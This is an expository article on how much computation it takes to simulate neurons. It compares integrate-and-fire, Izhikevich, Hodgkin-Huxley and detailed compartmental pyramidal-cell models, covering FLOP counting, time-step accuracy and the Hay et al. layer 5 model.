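# The Compute Cost of Simulating a Detailed Neuron: Reduced Models, Deep-Network Imitations and What They Imply for the Brain

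## Pyramidal cells, neuron models and how operations are counted

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. In 1907 Louis Lapicque proposed that a neuron fires once its summed input reaches a threshold, and in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that compute a neuron's voltage from ion channels that open and close. A computer can run a model like Lapicque's with a few arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, but a model that also includes the cell's branching shape and its many kinds of ion channel can need millions. Most of the argument over that gap is about the pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex.

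People care about the gap for different reasons. Some want to simulate a brain, which means reproducing what its cells do. Others want to know how much computing a machine needs to match a brain, which means performing the same tasks as well, by any method. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, studied matching for a foundation that wanted to forecast progress in AI. He compares the question to planning a bridge. If an old bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but we can't tell from this how few would be enough. Similarly, the number of operations a faithful cell model needs is directly relevant to simulating a brain, but for matching one it shows at most how many operations would be enough.

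Authors differ in how they use "emulation" and "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve "emulation" for a model that implements the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail, and use "simulation" for one that only has to produce the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write in the person's style but will probably invent a childhood memory when asked for one the diary leaves out.

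### How a pyramidal cell turns input into spikes

The pyramidal cell is named for the shape of its body, the soma. Several short basal dendrites branch from the base of the soma. One thick apical dendrite rises from the top and splits, far from the soma, into thin branches called the tuft. Spruston's (2008) review shows a rat pyramidal cell from layer 5, one of the deeper of the cortex's six layers, that measures 1,180 micrometres from top to bottom. Such a cell has about 10,000 synapses, according to Leleo and Segev (2021) in *Burst control*. Most of the excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions that cover the dendrites, while inhibitory synapses contact the soma, the axon and particular stretches of dendrite.

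At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative. When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse, the sending cell releases glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving membrane. Positive ions flow in, and the voltage there rises for some milliseconds. This rise spreads towards the soma and shrinks on the way. If enough of these rises add up to bring the start of the axon to threshold, usually about 20 millivolts above rest, sodium channels open in a runaway process and the cell fires a spike, which travels down the axon to other cells.

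Spruston gives figures for how much synaptic signals shrink on the way to the soma in a simulated hippocampal pyramidal cell whose dendrites contain no voltage-sensitive channels. A synapse close to the soma raises the somatic voltage by 0.2 to 0.3 millivolts, and one on the most distant branches raises it by less than 0.02. At one remote spot, the synapse raised the voltage in its own branch by about 13 millivolts and at the soma by 0.014, a loss of more than 900-fold. If this shrinkage were the dendrites' only effect, a modeller could give each synapse a fixed weight according to its distance from the soma, add up the weighted inputs at a single point, and lose little accuracy.

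Real dendrites contain voltage-sensitive channels, and some of their synaptic receptors are voltage-sensitive too. AMPA receptors, the ordinary glutamate receptors, open whenever glutamate binds, but NMDA receptors also need a raised local voltage, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks the channel. Nearby inputs therefore strengthen one another. The modelling study *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* activated growing numbers of synapses on a 20-micrometre stretch of one basal dendrite. Below ten synapses, AMPA current supplied most of the response. Above that, the NMDA contribution grew faster than the number of inputs, and at 19 synapses the branch produced an NMDA spike, a large event confined to the stretch that receives glutamate. Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues (2011), in *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model*, describe such spikes as 40 to 50 millivolts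 in size and 50 to 100 milliseconds long, compared with about a millisecond for an ordinary spike.

Spruston's review placed NMDA spikes in basal dendrites but not apical ones. A year later, *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2009) reported them in the fine branches of the apical tuft as well, and found that they are the main way distant input makes the cell fire.

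Layer 5 cells have another trigger zone high on the apical dendrite, where calcium channels can produce a broad calcium spike. Strong input to this zone can trigger one on its own. Each spike that begins in the axon also travels back up the apical trunk, and if it coincides with moderate input to the upper dendrite, the two together trigger a calcium spike, which then drives a burst of spikes at the soma. Leleo and Segev describe such bursts as a candidate mechanism for detecting when bottom-up input (mostly to the basal tree) coincides with top-down input (mostly to the apical tree). The review *Local processors* also describes a calcium-mediated event in human dendrites that lets a single branch compute "one or the other but not both", a function that classically requires a network with a hidden layer.

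The effect of one synapse therefore depends on what the rest of the dendritic tree is doing. To capture this, a model must track the voltage at many places at once, which accounts for most of the computation. It is less clear how much this dependence matters in a living animal. Most of the evidence on dendritic spikes comes from tissue slices, and Spruston left open how often, and under what conditions, they occur in an intact brain.

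### Five levels of model

*Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations* (Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, 2006) sorts neuron models into five levels, from most to least biologically detailed. A compartment is a piece of a neuron that the model treats as having one voltage.

| Level | What the model keeps | Typical use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Detailed compartmental | The reconstructed tree with its channels, in more than 1,000 compartments if the tree is complex | Testing how dendrites, channels and spikes interact | High cost; more parameters than the data can fix |
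| II. Reduced compartmental | A soma joined to one or a few dendritic compartments | Bursting; networks of thousands of cells | Little room for events within single branches |
| III. Single-compartment (point neuron) | One voltage, with or without explicit ion channels | Spike generation; large networks | No dendrites |
| IV. Cascade | A chain of linear filters, nonlinear functions and sometimes noise | Fitting recorded responses, above all in sensory systems | Poor transfer to new kinds of stimulus |
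| V. Black box | Only the probability of each response to each stimulus | Measuring how much information spikes carry | No mechanism |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model is the standard example of level III, and Carlsmith puts the cheaper integrate-and-fire family, the descendants of Lapicque's threshold, there too.

The computation required does not fall steadily from the top of this table to the bottom. Stand-in networks are artificial neural networks trained to reproduce a detailed cell's output from the same inputs. They ignore biological mechanism, as a black box does, and are structured as very long cascades. By Carlsmith's rough figures, the deep networks that predict single neurons need between ten and ten thousand times as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron. Some cascades need less computation. Herz and colleagues point to work in which a two-layer cascade captured how a pyramidal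 cell's dendritic tree combines steady inputs, though it failed when the inputs varied in time. This is partly because signals in a cascade run one way, whereas the compartments of a dendrite influence each other in both directions.

Level I models can also be wrong about the cells they represent. Herz and colleagues warn that elaborate models are based on too little data, because modellers often have to take parameters from different cells or even different preparations. Averaging the parameters does not solve this, since a model built from mean values can behave quite unlike the average cell, and rather different parameter sets can give nearly identical behaviour. Many of the accuracy figures for models that need less computation measure agreement with a level I model, so any error in the level I model affects them too.

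### What counts as an operation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed per second. Neural networks mostly perform multiply-accumulates, each of which is a multiplication followed by an addition and so counts as two FLOPs. Confusing the two units makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

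Other counting conventions change the totals by more. There is no agreed FLOP count for an exponential. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counts each one as ten FLOPs, and counts the test of whether a neuron has crossed threshold separately from the arithmetic. Precision also matters, since a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, while Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for synaptic events. FLOPs leave out the work of storing and moving data, which can be the larger problem. For simulations on the scale of a mammalian brain, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware limits.

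Neuron equations describe continuous change, so a program solves them in small time steps. At each step, it calculates how fast each quantity is changing, multiplies that rate by the length of the step, and adds the result to the current value. Izhikevich's leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in which input raises the voltage and a leak pulls it back, takes four FLOPs per step with this method. Models that only reset the voltage after a spike can use steps of one millisecond. Models that trace the shape of the spike need shorter steps, typically 0.1 to 0.25 milliseconds in Izhikevich's comparison.

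Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, write the cost of a network as the sum of a part for updating neurons and a part for delivering spikes. In FLOPs:

FLOP/s = (neurons × steps per second × FLOPs per step) + (synaptic events per second × FLOPs per event)

The number of synaptic events per second is neurons × synapses per neuron × average firing rate.

Simulating 10¹¹ neurons requires updating each neuron and adding up its synaptic inputs. Izhikevich counts 10 FLOPs per time step for an integrate-and-fire neuron that adapts its firing rate. With a time step of one millisecond (1,000 steps a second), the updates take 10¹¹ × 1,000 × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once per second, and adding a synaptic weight to the receiving cell's total takes one FLOP, the synaptic inputs take 10¹¹ × 10,000 × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The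 total is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The neuron and synapse parts are equal only because of the numbers chosen. Cutting the time step to 0.1 milliseconds raises the neuron part tenfold and leaves the synapse part unchanged, and a more elaborate neuron model also raises only the neuron part. Brette and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the low firing rates of the cortex, where updating the neurons is likely to dominate at fine time steps even though synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one.

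The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. This is nearly right for simple synapses. If the current from every synapse on a cell decays in the same linear way, the program can add the currents into a single variable and update it once per step, with mathematically identical results. Brette and colleagues name NMDA synapses among the exceptions, because they are nonlinear. A cell whose 10,000 synapses each needed a separate update every 0.1 milliseconds would require 10⁸ synapse updates a second, against 10⁴ spike deliveries at one spike per second per synapse. Much of the disagreement about how much computation a pyramidal cell requires is over whether a model can avoid those updates.

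### Updating by the clock or by the spike

A clock-driven program updates every neuron at every time step. An event-driven program updates a neuron only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one go how its state has changed since the last update. Because cortical cells fire rarely, the event-driven method seems to need less computation.

Event-driven updating, which updates a neuron only when a spike arrives, often saves no computation. A cell with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, needs 10,000 updates a second. That is as many as a simulation with a fixed time step of 0.1 milliseconds needs, and ten times as many as one with a one-millisecond step. If input spikes arrive at a tenth of that rate, event-driven updating only matches the one-millisecond simulation. Each update also takes more computation, because the program must keep a queue of future spikes in order and,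 when synaptic currents continue after a spike arrives, recalculate when the cell will next fire.

A more basic limit is that jumping from one event to the next requires a formula for the neuron's state at any later time. Simple integrate-and-fire models have such a formula, but Hodgkin-Huxley models do not, so a program has to step through their equations, although it can take longer steps while the cell is quiet. In practice many large simulations mix the methods, updating neurons at regular time steps and synapses only when a spike arrives. The cost formula above describes this mixture.

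Clock-driven programs can save FLOPs by using a longer time step, but they lose some accuracy because spikes can then occur only at those steps. Brette and colleagues tested this on a network of 225 simple neurons, each connected to all the others. Average firing rates barely depended on the method, but moments when most of the cells fired together came late, disappeared or appeared when they should not have, depending on the method or the time step.

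### Scoring a model

A neuron model that needs little compute is useful only if it is accurate enough, and neuroscientists have not settled how accurate that is. They still argue over whether the brain uses the exact times of spikes or mainly their rate. Carlsmith notes that someone could predict a lot about human conversation from typical volume, common sounds and turn-taking, yet be unable to produce a meaningful sentence. A neuron model could similarly predict many features of a cell's output and miss the ones that matter. Without a test for this, most studies report one of three scores.

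Variance explained measures how well a model predicts a continuous quantity, such as the voltage at the soma. It equals one minus the model's mean squared error divided by the variance of the true signal. If the voltage typically strays 4 millivolts from its mean and the model is typically off by 1 millivolt, the score is 1 − 1/16, or about 94 per cent. A model can score well by following the slow drift of the voltage while getting the spikes wrong, so researchers usually report a separate score for spikes.

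Spike coincidence counts how many of the model's spikes fall within a few milliseconds of a real one. The usual version subtracts the matches that random firing at the same rate would produce, then divides by the average number of spikes in the two trains, with a small correction so that perfect agreement scores 1. A real cell given the same input twice does not fire identically, so many studies divide the raw score by the score the cell's own repeated responses get when compared with each other. Carlsmith's table includes a two-compartment model of a layer 5 cell that scored 50 per cent raw and 72 per cent after this scaling, which implies that the cell's own responses matched each other with a score of about 70 per cent. Comparing two models therefore requires knowing which figure each study reported.

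Spike AUC suits models that output a spike score for every millisecond. It is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because spikes are so rare, an AUC close to 1 can make a model look more accurate than it is. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each one with a spike. An AUC of 0.99 then means that, on average, about ten of those silent milliseconds score higher than the one with the spike.

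## Operation counts for single-compartment models

Most of the quoted operation counts for point neurons come from a chart Izhikevich published in 2004. In it, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, his own model 13 and the Hodgkin-Huxley model 1,200. The time step in the chart varies by model, though, which accounts for much of the gap between his model and Hodgkin-Huxley. Researchers later ran both models with steps short enough for an accurate solution and found that they needed about the same amount of computation.

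### Counting one step

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a single variable, the voltage V:

τ dV/dt = RI − V

If V reaches the threshold, V returns to its resting value.

Here I is the input current, R is the resistance of the membrane, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. The simple stepping method described earlier is called forward Euler. With a step of length h, it gives:

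V ← V + (h/τ)(RI − V)

A program can calculate h/τ once in advance. Each step then takes five FLOPs: two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison of V with the threshold.

The Izhikevich model, from *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003), adds a recovery variable u, which stands for the channel activity that pulls the voltage back down after a spike:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

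du/dt = a(bV − u)

If V reaches 30 millivolts, V returns to c and u rises by d.

The constants a, b, c and d determine what kind of cell the model imitates. *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013), for example, turns regular-firing excitatory cells into fast-firing inhibitory ones by changing only a and d. Once the voltage is high enough, the V² term makes it rise faster and faster, so the model needs no fixed threshold. The 30 millivolts is only the peak at which the program cuts off the spike. In a one-millisecond step, the voltage equation takes three multiplications and five additions or subtractions, and the recovery equation takes four FLOPs. The test for the peak brings the total to 13, which agrees with Izhikevich's figure.

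The Hodgkin-Huxley model has four variables. The voltage depends on the input current and on three currents through the membrane, one of sodium, one of potassium and one general leak:

C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h(V − ENa) − gK n⁴(V − EK) − gL(V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacitance. Each g is the conductance when all the channels of that type are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The other three variables, m, h and n, are gates: numbers between 0 and 1 that together give the share of channels open at a given moment. Each gate follows an equation of the same form, here for n:

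dn/dt = αn(1 − n) − βn n

The opening rate α and the closing rate β depend on the voltage. Each of the six rates contains one exponential. For instance, βn is 0.125 exp(−V/80).

Izhikevich assumes ten FLOPs per exponential, so the exponentials in one Euler step take 60 FLOPs. The arithmetic around them takes about 20, updating the three gates takes 18, and updating the voltage takes 18. The total is 116, close to his figure of 120. He used a step of 0.1 milliseconds, so one simulated millisecond takes ten steps and 1,200 FLOPs. The exponentials account for about half of the total, and at 20 FLOPs each, the same step would take 176.

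### Izhikevich's comparison of cost and behaviour

Izhikevich counted operations for eleven models in all, using forward Euler throughout. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Time step (ms) | FLOPs per step | FLOPs per simulated ms | Firing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 5 | Steady firing only; no bursts or delayed spikes |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 7 | 7 | Adds delayed spikes and a movable threshold; no bursts |
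| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 1 | 10 | 10 | Adds firing that slows down |
| Izhikevich | 1 | 13 | 13 | All 20 behaviours |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 0.25 | 18 | 72 | Many cells with a preferred rhythm; no bursts |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 0.25 | 30 | 120 | All 20 in principle |
| Wilson | 0.25 | 45 | 180 | All 20, with parameters that are hard to find |
| Morris-Lecar | 0.1 | 60 | 600 | Various kinds of spiking; steady bursting needs an extra equation |
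| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 | 120 | 1,200 | All 20, if tuned |

The 20 behaviours are responses of real neurons to simple injected currents. Under a steady current, some cells fire steadily, some fire once and stop, some fire in bursts, and the most common excitatory cells of the cortex fire fast at first and then slow down. As the current rises, some cells begin firing at a few spikes a second, while others stay silent until they start at perhaps 40 spikes a second.

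Several of the behaviours involve timing. A resonator fires in response to a pair of pulses only if the gap between them matches its own rhythm, whereas an integrator responds best to pulses that arrive close together. Inhibition can also lead to spikes. Some cells spike when inhibition ends, and certain cells in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, fire while it lasts. An excitatory pulse too weak to trigger a spike on its own may succeed if a brief inhibitory pulse comes first.

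Izhikevich tuned the parameters separately for each behaviour because some behaviours, such as being an integrator and being a resonator, can't occur in the same cell at the same time. A score of 20 therefore means that the equations can be tuned to behave like many kinds of cell, but it doesn't measure how closely they match any particular one. The tests also inject current at a single point, so they don't test what dendrites do with thousands of inputs. An empty square in the chart marks a behaviour that the model should be able to show but for which Izhikevich didn't find suitable parameters in a reasonable time.

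Izhikevich advised people simulating the cortex to avoid the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron "by all means" unless they wanted to prove something mathematically, and to use Hodgkin-Huxley only for small numbers of cells. Later papers reused his figures. *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks* (2011) cites 1,200 FLOPs as the reason that Hodgkin-Huxley doesn't suit large networks, and *A Brief History of Excitable Map-Based Neurons and Neural Networks* (2013) says this is almost 100 times as many as the Izhikevich model needs. The survey *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) still recommends the Izhikevich model, with one-millisecond steps, for large brain simulations because it is efficient.

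Hodgkin-Huxley takes about 92 times as many FLOPs as the Izhikevich model to simulate the same length of time (1,200 against 13). It takes about nine times as many per step, and the remaining factor of ten comes from its shorter steps. Izhikevich says he chose each model's step length to give reasonable accuracy, but he set no numerical target that every model had to meet.

### Why the models need short steps

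When a quantity decays towards a resting value with time constant τ, each Euler step of length h multiplies its distance from that value by 1 − h/τ. If h is a tenth of τ, the distance shrinks by 10 per cent, close to the true 9.5. If h is more than twice τ, the factor falls below −1, and the calculated value overshoots the resting value by more at each step. During a Hodgkin-Huxley spike, so many channels open that the voltage's time constant falls to a small fraction of a millisecond, so a step that works well between spikes can make the calculation unstable.

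Equations like these are called stiff, and the longest usable time step depends on the cell. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* reports tests of several step sizes on a Hodgkin-Huxley-type neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The spike was wrong with a step of 0.05 milliseconds and began to look right at 0.03. The paper's simulations used 0.005, or 200 steps per millisecond, with a method that evaluates the equations twice per step.

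The Izhikevich model has a different problem because its voltage accelerates as it rises. Leaving out u and I, the equation gives a rise of 4 millivolts per millisecond at −40 millivolts, 26 at −30 and 140 at 0. A one-millisecond step can therefore jump from well below the peak to far above it, and the simulation can only estimate when within that millisecond the spike happened. An error in the spike time also changes u at the reset, which affects the timing of the next spike.

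Long time steps cause errors even in the integrate-and-fire model. In *Biologically-Inspired Spiking Neural Networks with Hebbian Learning for Vision Processing* (2008), Long and Gupta compared the model's simulated firing rate with the exact rate from its equation, using steps of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 milliseconds. Only the results from the shortest step agreed well. At 200 spikes a second, a step of 1 millisecond leaves just five steps between spikes. They suggest about 100 steps between spikes at the highest expected firing rate, or a step of 0.05 milliseconds at 200 spikes a second.

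### Giving every model an accurate step

Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found the time step that the integrate-and-fire, Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models each need for an accurate solution, then compared how much computation they require. They tested the models in regular firing with three integration methods. Integrate-and-fire needed the least computation, and the other two needed comparable amounts.

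Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, point out that this result was for a version of Hodgkin-Huxley that calculates the rates α and β in advance for a range of voltages and then looks them up in tables, a shortcut that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves suggested. By the count above, this removes the exponentials and the arithmetic around them, leaving about 36 FLOPs and six lookups per step.

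Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, give a fuller account of this kind of test. They drove each model with a constant current to fire at about 70, 90 or 120 spikes a second, and used steps from 0.0001 to 1 millisecond. They compared three methods:

- Forward Euler evaluates the equations once per step.
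- Fourth-order Runge-Kutta evaluates them four times, at the start, twice in the middle and at the end of the step, and takes a weighted average.
- Exponential Euler treats each variable as decaying exponentially towards a fixed target during the step. Its correction factor is exp(−h/τ), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the step can't overshoot.

The reference for each model was its own Runge-Kutta solution with a time step of 0.0001 milliseconds. In that solution, the Izhikevich model fired 11 times over 100 milliseconds. With a step of one millisecond, it fired 9 times using forward Euler, 4 using Runge-Kutta and 13 using exponential Euler. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, all three methods gave 11 spikes, so checking only the firing rate would not have distinguished them. Only Runge-Kutta put the spikes at the right times, with a spike coincidence score of 1, compared with 0.19 for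 forward Euler and 0.03 for exponential Euler.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model also needed more computation than Izhikevich had estimated. His figure of 1,200 assumed forward Euler with a step of 0.1 milliseconds, but Valadez-Godínez and colleagues report no values for that combination, presumably because the calculation diverged. Exponential Euler ran at that step but produced 7 spikes instead of 8. Forward Euler worked well at 0.01 milliseconds.

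Their best compromise between accuracy and running time was a step of 0.01 milliseconds for every model, with forward Euler for Hodgkin-Huxley and Runge-Kutta for Izhikevich. With these settings, each step of the Izhikevich model takes 65 FLOPs: 40 for four evaluations of the equations at 10 each, 12 for preparing the three intermediate points, 12 for the final average, and 1 for the peak test.

| Model | FLOPs per ms at Izhikevich's steps | FLOPs per ms at 0.01 ms steps | Measured running time at 0.01 ms steps (integrate-and-fire = 1) |
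|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 500 | 1 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 6,500 | 5 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 12,000 | 7 |

With time steps short enough for accurate results, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.8 times as many FLOPs as the Izhikevich model, instead of 92 times. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues found that Hodgkin-Huxley took 24 to 40 per cent longer to run in their tests, which simulated 100 milliseconds at 70 spikes a second. They wrote the programs in Python, which spends much of its time on overhead around each operation, so an exponential takes little longer than an addition. The gap might well be larger in a compiled program.

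### How much accuracy is enough

The two models need nearly the same amount of computation only when the solution must be accurate. In the same tests, the Izhikevich model with one-millisecond Euler steps ran more than 400 times faster than Hodgkin-Huxley with steps of 0.01 milliseconds. The Izhikevich model also needs little computation at intermediate accuracy. With Runge-Kutta steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it matched the reference spikes over 100 milliseconds using about 650 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Hodgkin-Huxley could probably use steps somewhat longer than 0.01 milliseconds too, but the study didn't test any between 0.01 and 0.1.

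Errors in the integrate-and-fire and Izhikevich models build up with each reset, and the cells in these tests fired 70 to 120 times a second. A cortical cell that fires about once a second would reset far less often, so a longer time step might cause less error. But the tests used constant current, which is an easier input than the thousands of irregular ones a cell in a network receives.

A modeller may not need to solve the Izhikevich equations exactly. Nobody derived them from membrane physics, so the exact solution is not necessarily more accurate than an approximate one. A modeller could treat the one-millisecond update rule as the model itself and adjust its constants until it behaves like the cell of interest, in which case 13 FLOPs per millisecond is a fair count. *A Brief History of Excitable Map-Based Neurons and Neural Networks* surveys neurons defined this way, by rules that go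 from one step to the next with no underlying continuous equation. But a modeller who does this can't change the step and expect the same behaviour, and needs to check the behaviours in Izhikevich's chart at the step used.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model can also be simulated with less compute. *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks* applies a relative of exponential Euler, which separates each variable's fast decay from the rest of its equation and solves the decay exactly. This adds an exponential for each of the four variables, or about 40 FLOPs per step by Izhikevich's convention, but it allows longer steps.

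*Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (Tian and Zhou, 2021) describes three such methods, including one that shortens the step only during spikes. All three can use steps ten times longer than ordinary Runge-Kutta methods and still reproduce the original network's statistics, such as how fast two nearly identical runs drift apart, which is a looser standard than matching every spike. Taking a tenth as many steps reduces the operation count nearly tenfold, after allowing for the extra operations these methods add.

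### The 2020 re-examination

Valadez-Godínez and colleagues (2020) reject three widely accepted claims: that Hodgkin-Huxley is prohibitively expensive to compute, that the Izhikevich model is as efficient as integrate-and-fire, and that the Izhikevich model is more efficient than Hodgkin-Huxley. They found that Hodgkin-Huxley without tables was accurate, efficient and low in computational cost, while the Izhikevich model had the highest cost of all. They conclude that FLOPs indicate computational cost in theory but not in practice.

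This ranking differs from their 2017 ranking, in which Hodgkin-Huxley took the most running time, followed by Izhikevich, the table version and integrate-and-fire. The way they score cost may explain the change. In 2017, the cost score was one minus the ratio of a model's running time to that of its own slow reference solution, so a slower reference gives a better score. At 70 spikes a second over 100 milliseconds, Hodgkin-Huxley took 0.031 seconds and Izhikevich 0.022, yet Hodgkin-Huxley got the better cost score, 0.997 against 0.992. The 2020 paper also uses normalised scores, and if they work the same way, "inexpensive" there means fast compared with the model's own reference.

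The overall efficiency scores from 2017 are also very close, ranging from 0.866 for Izhikevich to 0.872 for Hodgkin-Huxley when averaged over all the tests. They also depend on weights the authors chose, which count computation twice as much as spike timing. The raw times and FLOP counts are safer evidence. They support Skocik and Long's finding that the two models need similar amounts of computation at matched accuracy, but not the claim that Hodgkin-Huxley needs less.

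### Accurate solutions of the wrong equations

These scores measure how closely a fast program matches a slow program solving the same equations, not how closely either matches recordings from a neuron. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to the squid giant axon, which has essentially no dendrites and fewer kinds of channel than a pyramidal cell. Izhikevich notes that the model shows only a limited range of behaviour with its original parameters. Modellers can add more channels, and by the count above, each channel with one gate adds roughly 35 FLOPs per step.

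Extra channels at least add parameters that a modeller can measure, because conductances and gating rates are properties of real membranes. The Izhikevich model has less that can be checked against measurements because, as *IzhiRISC-V* (2025) points out, the biological parameters don't appear in it directly. A modeller has to choose its constants by comparing the model's output with a cell's.

Models with measurable parameters can be unfaithful too. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* ran three simple computational tests on three publicly available compartmental models of layer 5 pyramidal cells. It concluded that current models of this kind are ad hoc and work poorly on problems other than the specific ones they were built for.

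## Detailed models of the whole cell: counted and measured cost

A detailed model of a pyramidal cell repeats Hodgkin-Huxley calculations in hundreds of places along the dendrites. By a rough count, it takes a few million FLOPs per simulated millisecond, about 500 times as many as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron simulated with accurate time steps. Supercomputers and graphics chips run large networks at far below their peak speeds because they spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic.

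### From a cable to compartments

In papers from 1959 onwards, Wilfrid Rall treated the dendrite as a leaky electrical cable. Current that enters at a synapse flows along the inside of the dendrite, against the resistance of the fluid there, and some of it escapes through the membrane on the way. In an unbranched dendrite of diameter d, the voltage V at distance x follows the cable equation:

Cm ∂V/∂t = (d/4Ra) ∂²V/∂x² − Im

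Cm is the membrane capacitance per unit area, Ra is the resistivity of the fluid inside the cell, and Im is the current that leaves through channels and synapses. The ∂²V/∂x² term describes current flow along the dendrite. It is positive where the voltage is lower than on either side, so current flows in and raises the voltage.

Once the membrane contains voltage-sensitive channels, this equation has no general formula for a solution. A program therefore cuts the tree into compartments, each short enough that the voltage hardly varies within it. Compartment i then follows an ordinary equation in time:

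Ci dVi/dt = Σ gij(Vj − Vi) − Ii

The sum runs over the compartments that touch compartment i. There are usually two of these along an unbranched stretch and three at a fork. The conductance gij depends on the thickness and length of the connecting pieces. Everything else is the same as in a point neuron, with Ii as the total current through the compartment's own channels and synapses.

Short compartments make long time steps unstable, because neighbouring voltages even out very quickly. In a dendrite 2 micrometres thick, divided into compartments 20 micrometres long, with typical capacitance (2 microfarads per square centimetre) and resistivity (100 ohm-centimetres), neighbouring compartments even out with a time constant of about 0.016 milliseconds. Forward Euler then becomes unstable with steps longer than about 0.008 milliseconds. Halving the compartment length cuts that limit to a quarter.

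Simulators avoid the limit with an implicit method. Forward Euler calculates the flow between compartments from the voltages at the start of the step, whereas an implicit method uses the still unknown voltages at the end. This keeps the flow between compartments stable even with long steps, although long steps still lose accuracy. Because each unknown voltage depends on its neighbours, the program has to solve for all of them together.

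A typical step goes like this:

1. The program updates the channel gates in every compartment by exponential Euler, holding the voltage fixed.
2. It adds up the conductances of all the channels and synapses in each compartment. With the gates fixed, the current depends on the voltage in a straight line.
3. It solves the resulting linear equations, one per compartment, for the new voltages.

Solving N linear equations by the general method takes about ⅔N³ operations, or 170 million for a cell with 639 compartments. The equations for a dendritic tree take far fewer because the tree has no loops. A compartment at the tip of a branch touches only one neighbour, so its equation gives its voltage in terms of that neighbour's. Substituting this into the neighbour's equation removes the tip from the problem and makes the neighbour the new tip. The program repeats this until only the soma is left,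 solves for the soma's voltage, and then works back outwards to find the other voltages.

The inward pass takes five FLOPs per compartment and the outward pass three, so calculating the voltages of 639 compartments takes about 5,100 FLOPs. This is a small part of the total, and most of the arithmetic goes into the channels.

### The layer 5 cell model

Most studies that imitate a detailed neuron copy the one that Hay, Hill and colleagues built in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (2011). They started from the reconstructed shape of a single cell from a 36-day-old rat and gave it ten voltage- or calcium-sensitive currents: two of sodium, five of potassium, two of calcium, and one mixed-ion current that switches on when the membrane becomes more negative. They took the equations for how each channel opens and closes from published experiments. That left 22 free parameters, mainly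 the density of each type of channel in each part of the cell.

Hay and colleagues chose these parameters by matching 20 features of real recordings. Ten features, such as the spike rate, the spike height and the delay before the first spike, describe how the soma fires under a steady two-second current. These came from 11 cells at three current strengths. The other ten describe the burst that a calcium spike in the apical dendrite causes at the soma. The team took those from earlier literature and from recordings of five cells.

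The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which varied the better models in a population of 1,000 candidates and repeated this for 500 generations. This took two to five days on 240 processor cores or on 1,024 cores of a supercomputer. A model generally passed if its features fell within two or three standard deviations of the recorded averages.

A model that matched one kind of behaviour did not necessarily match the other. The search found 899 acceptable models of the burst, but the example shown fired too slowly under steady current. It also found 52 acceptable models of steady firing, but the example shown could not produce a calcium spike, however strong the input to the dendrite. Fitting all 20 features at once failed even with a population of 5,000. Hay and colleagues then took the burst model that did best on steady firing, kept its dendritic parameters fixed, and searched again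 over the soma alone. This produced four models that were acceptable for both behaviours, one of which is their main example.

That model also reproduced behavior it was not fitted to. Five spikes at the soma set off a calcium spike in the dendrite only when they came faster than about 100 a second, close to the average threshold in real cells. The same channel densities worked much worse on other cells' shapes. On a second, similar cell, a single brief pulse to the soma caused a burst, unlike in the recordings. On a third cell, whose apical dendrite forks much closer to the soma, even the response to steady current was wrong. It is therefore safer to treat the result as a model of one cell than of the cell type.

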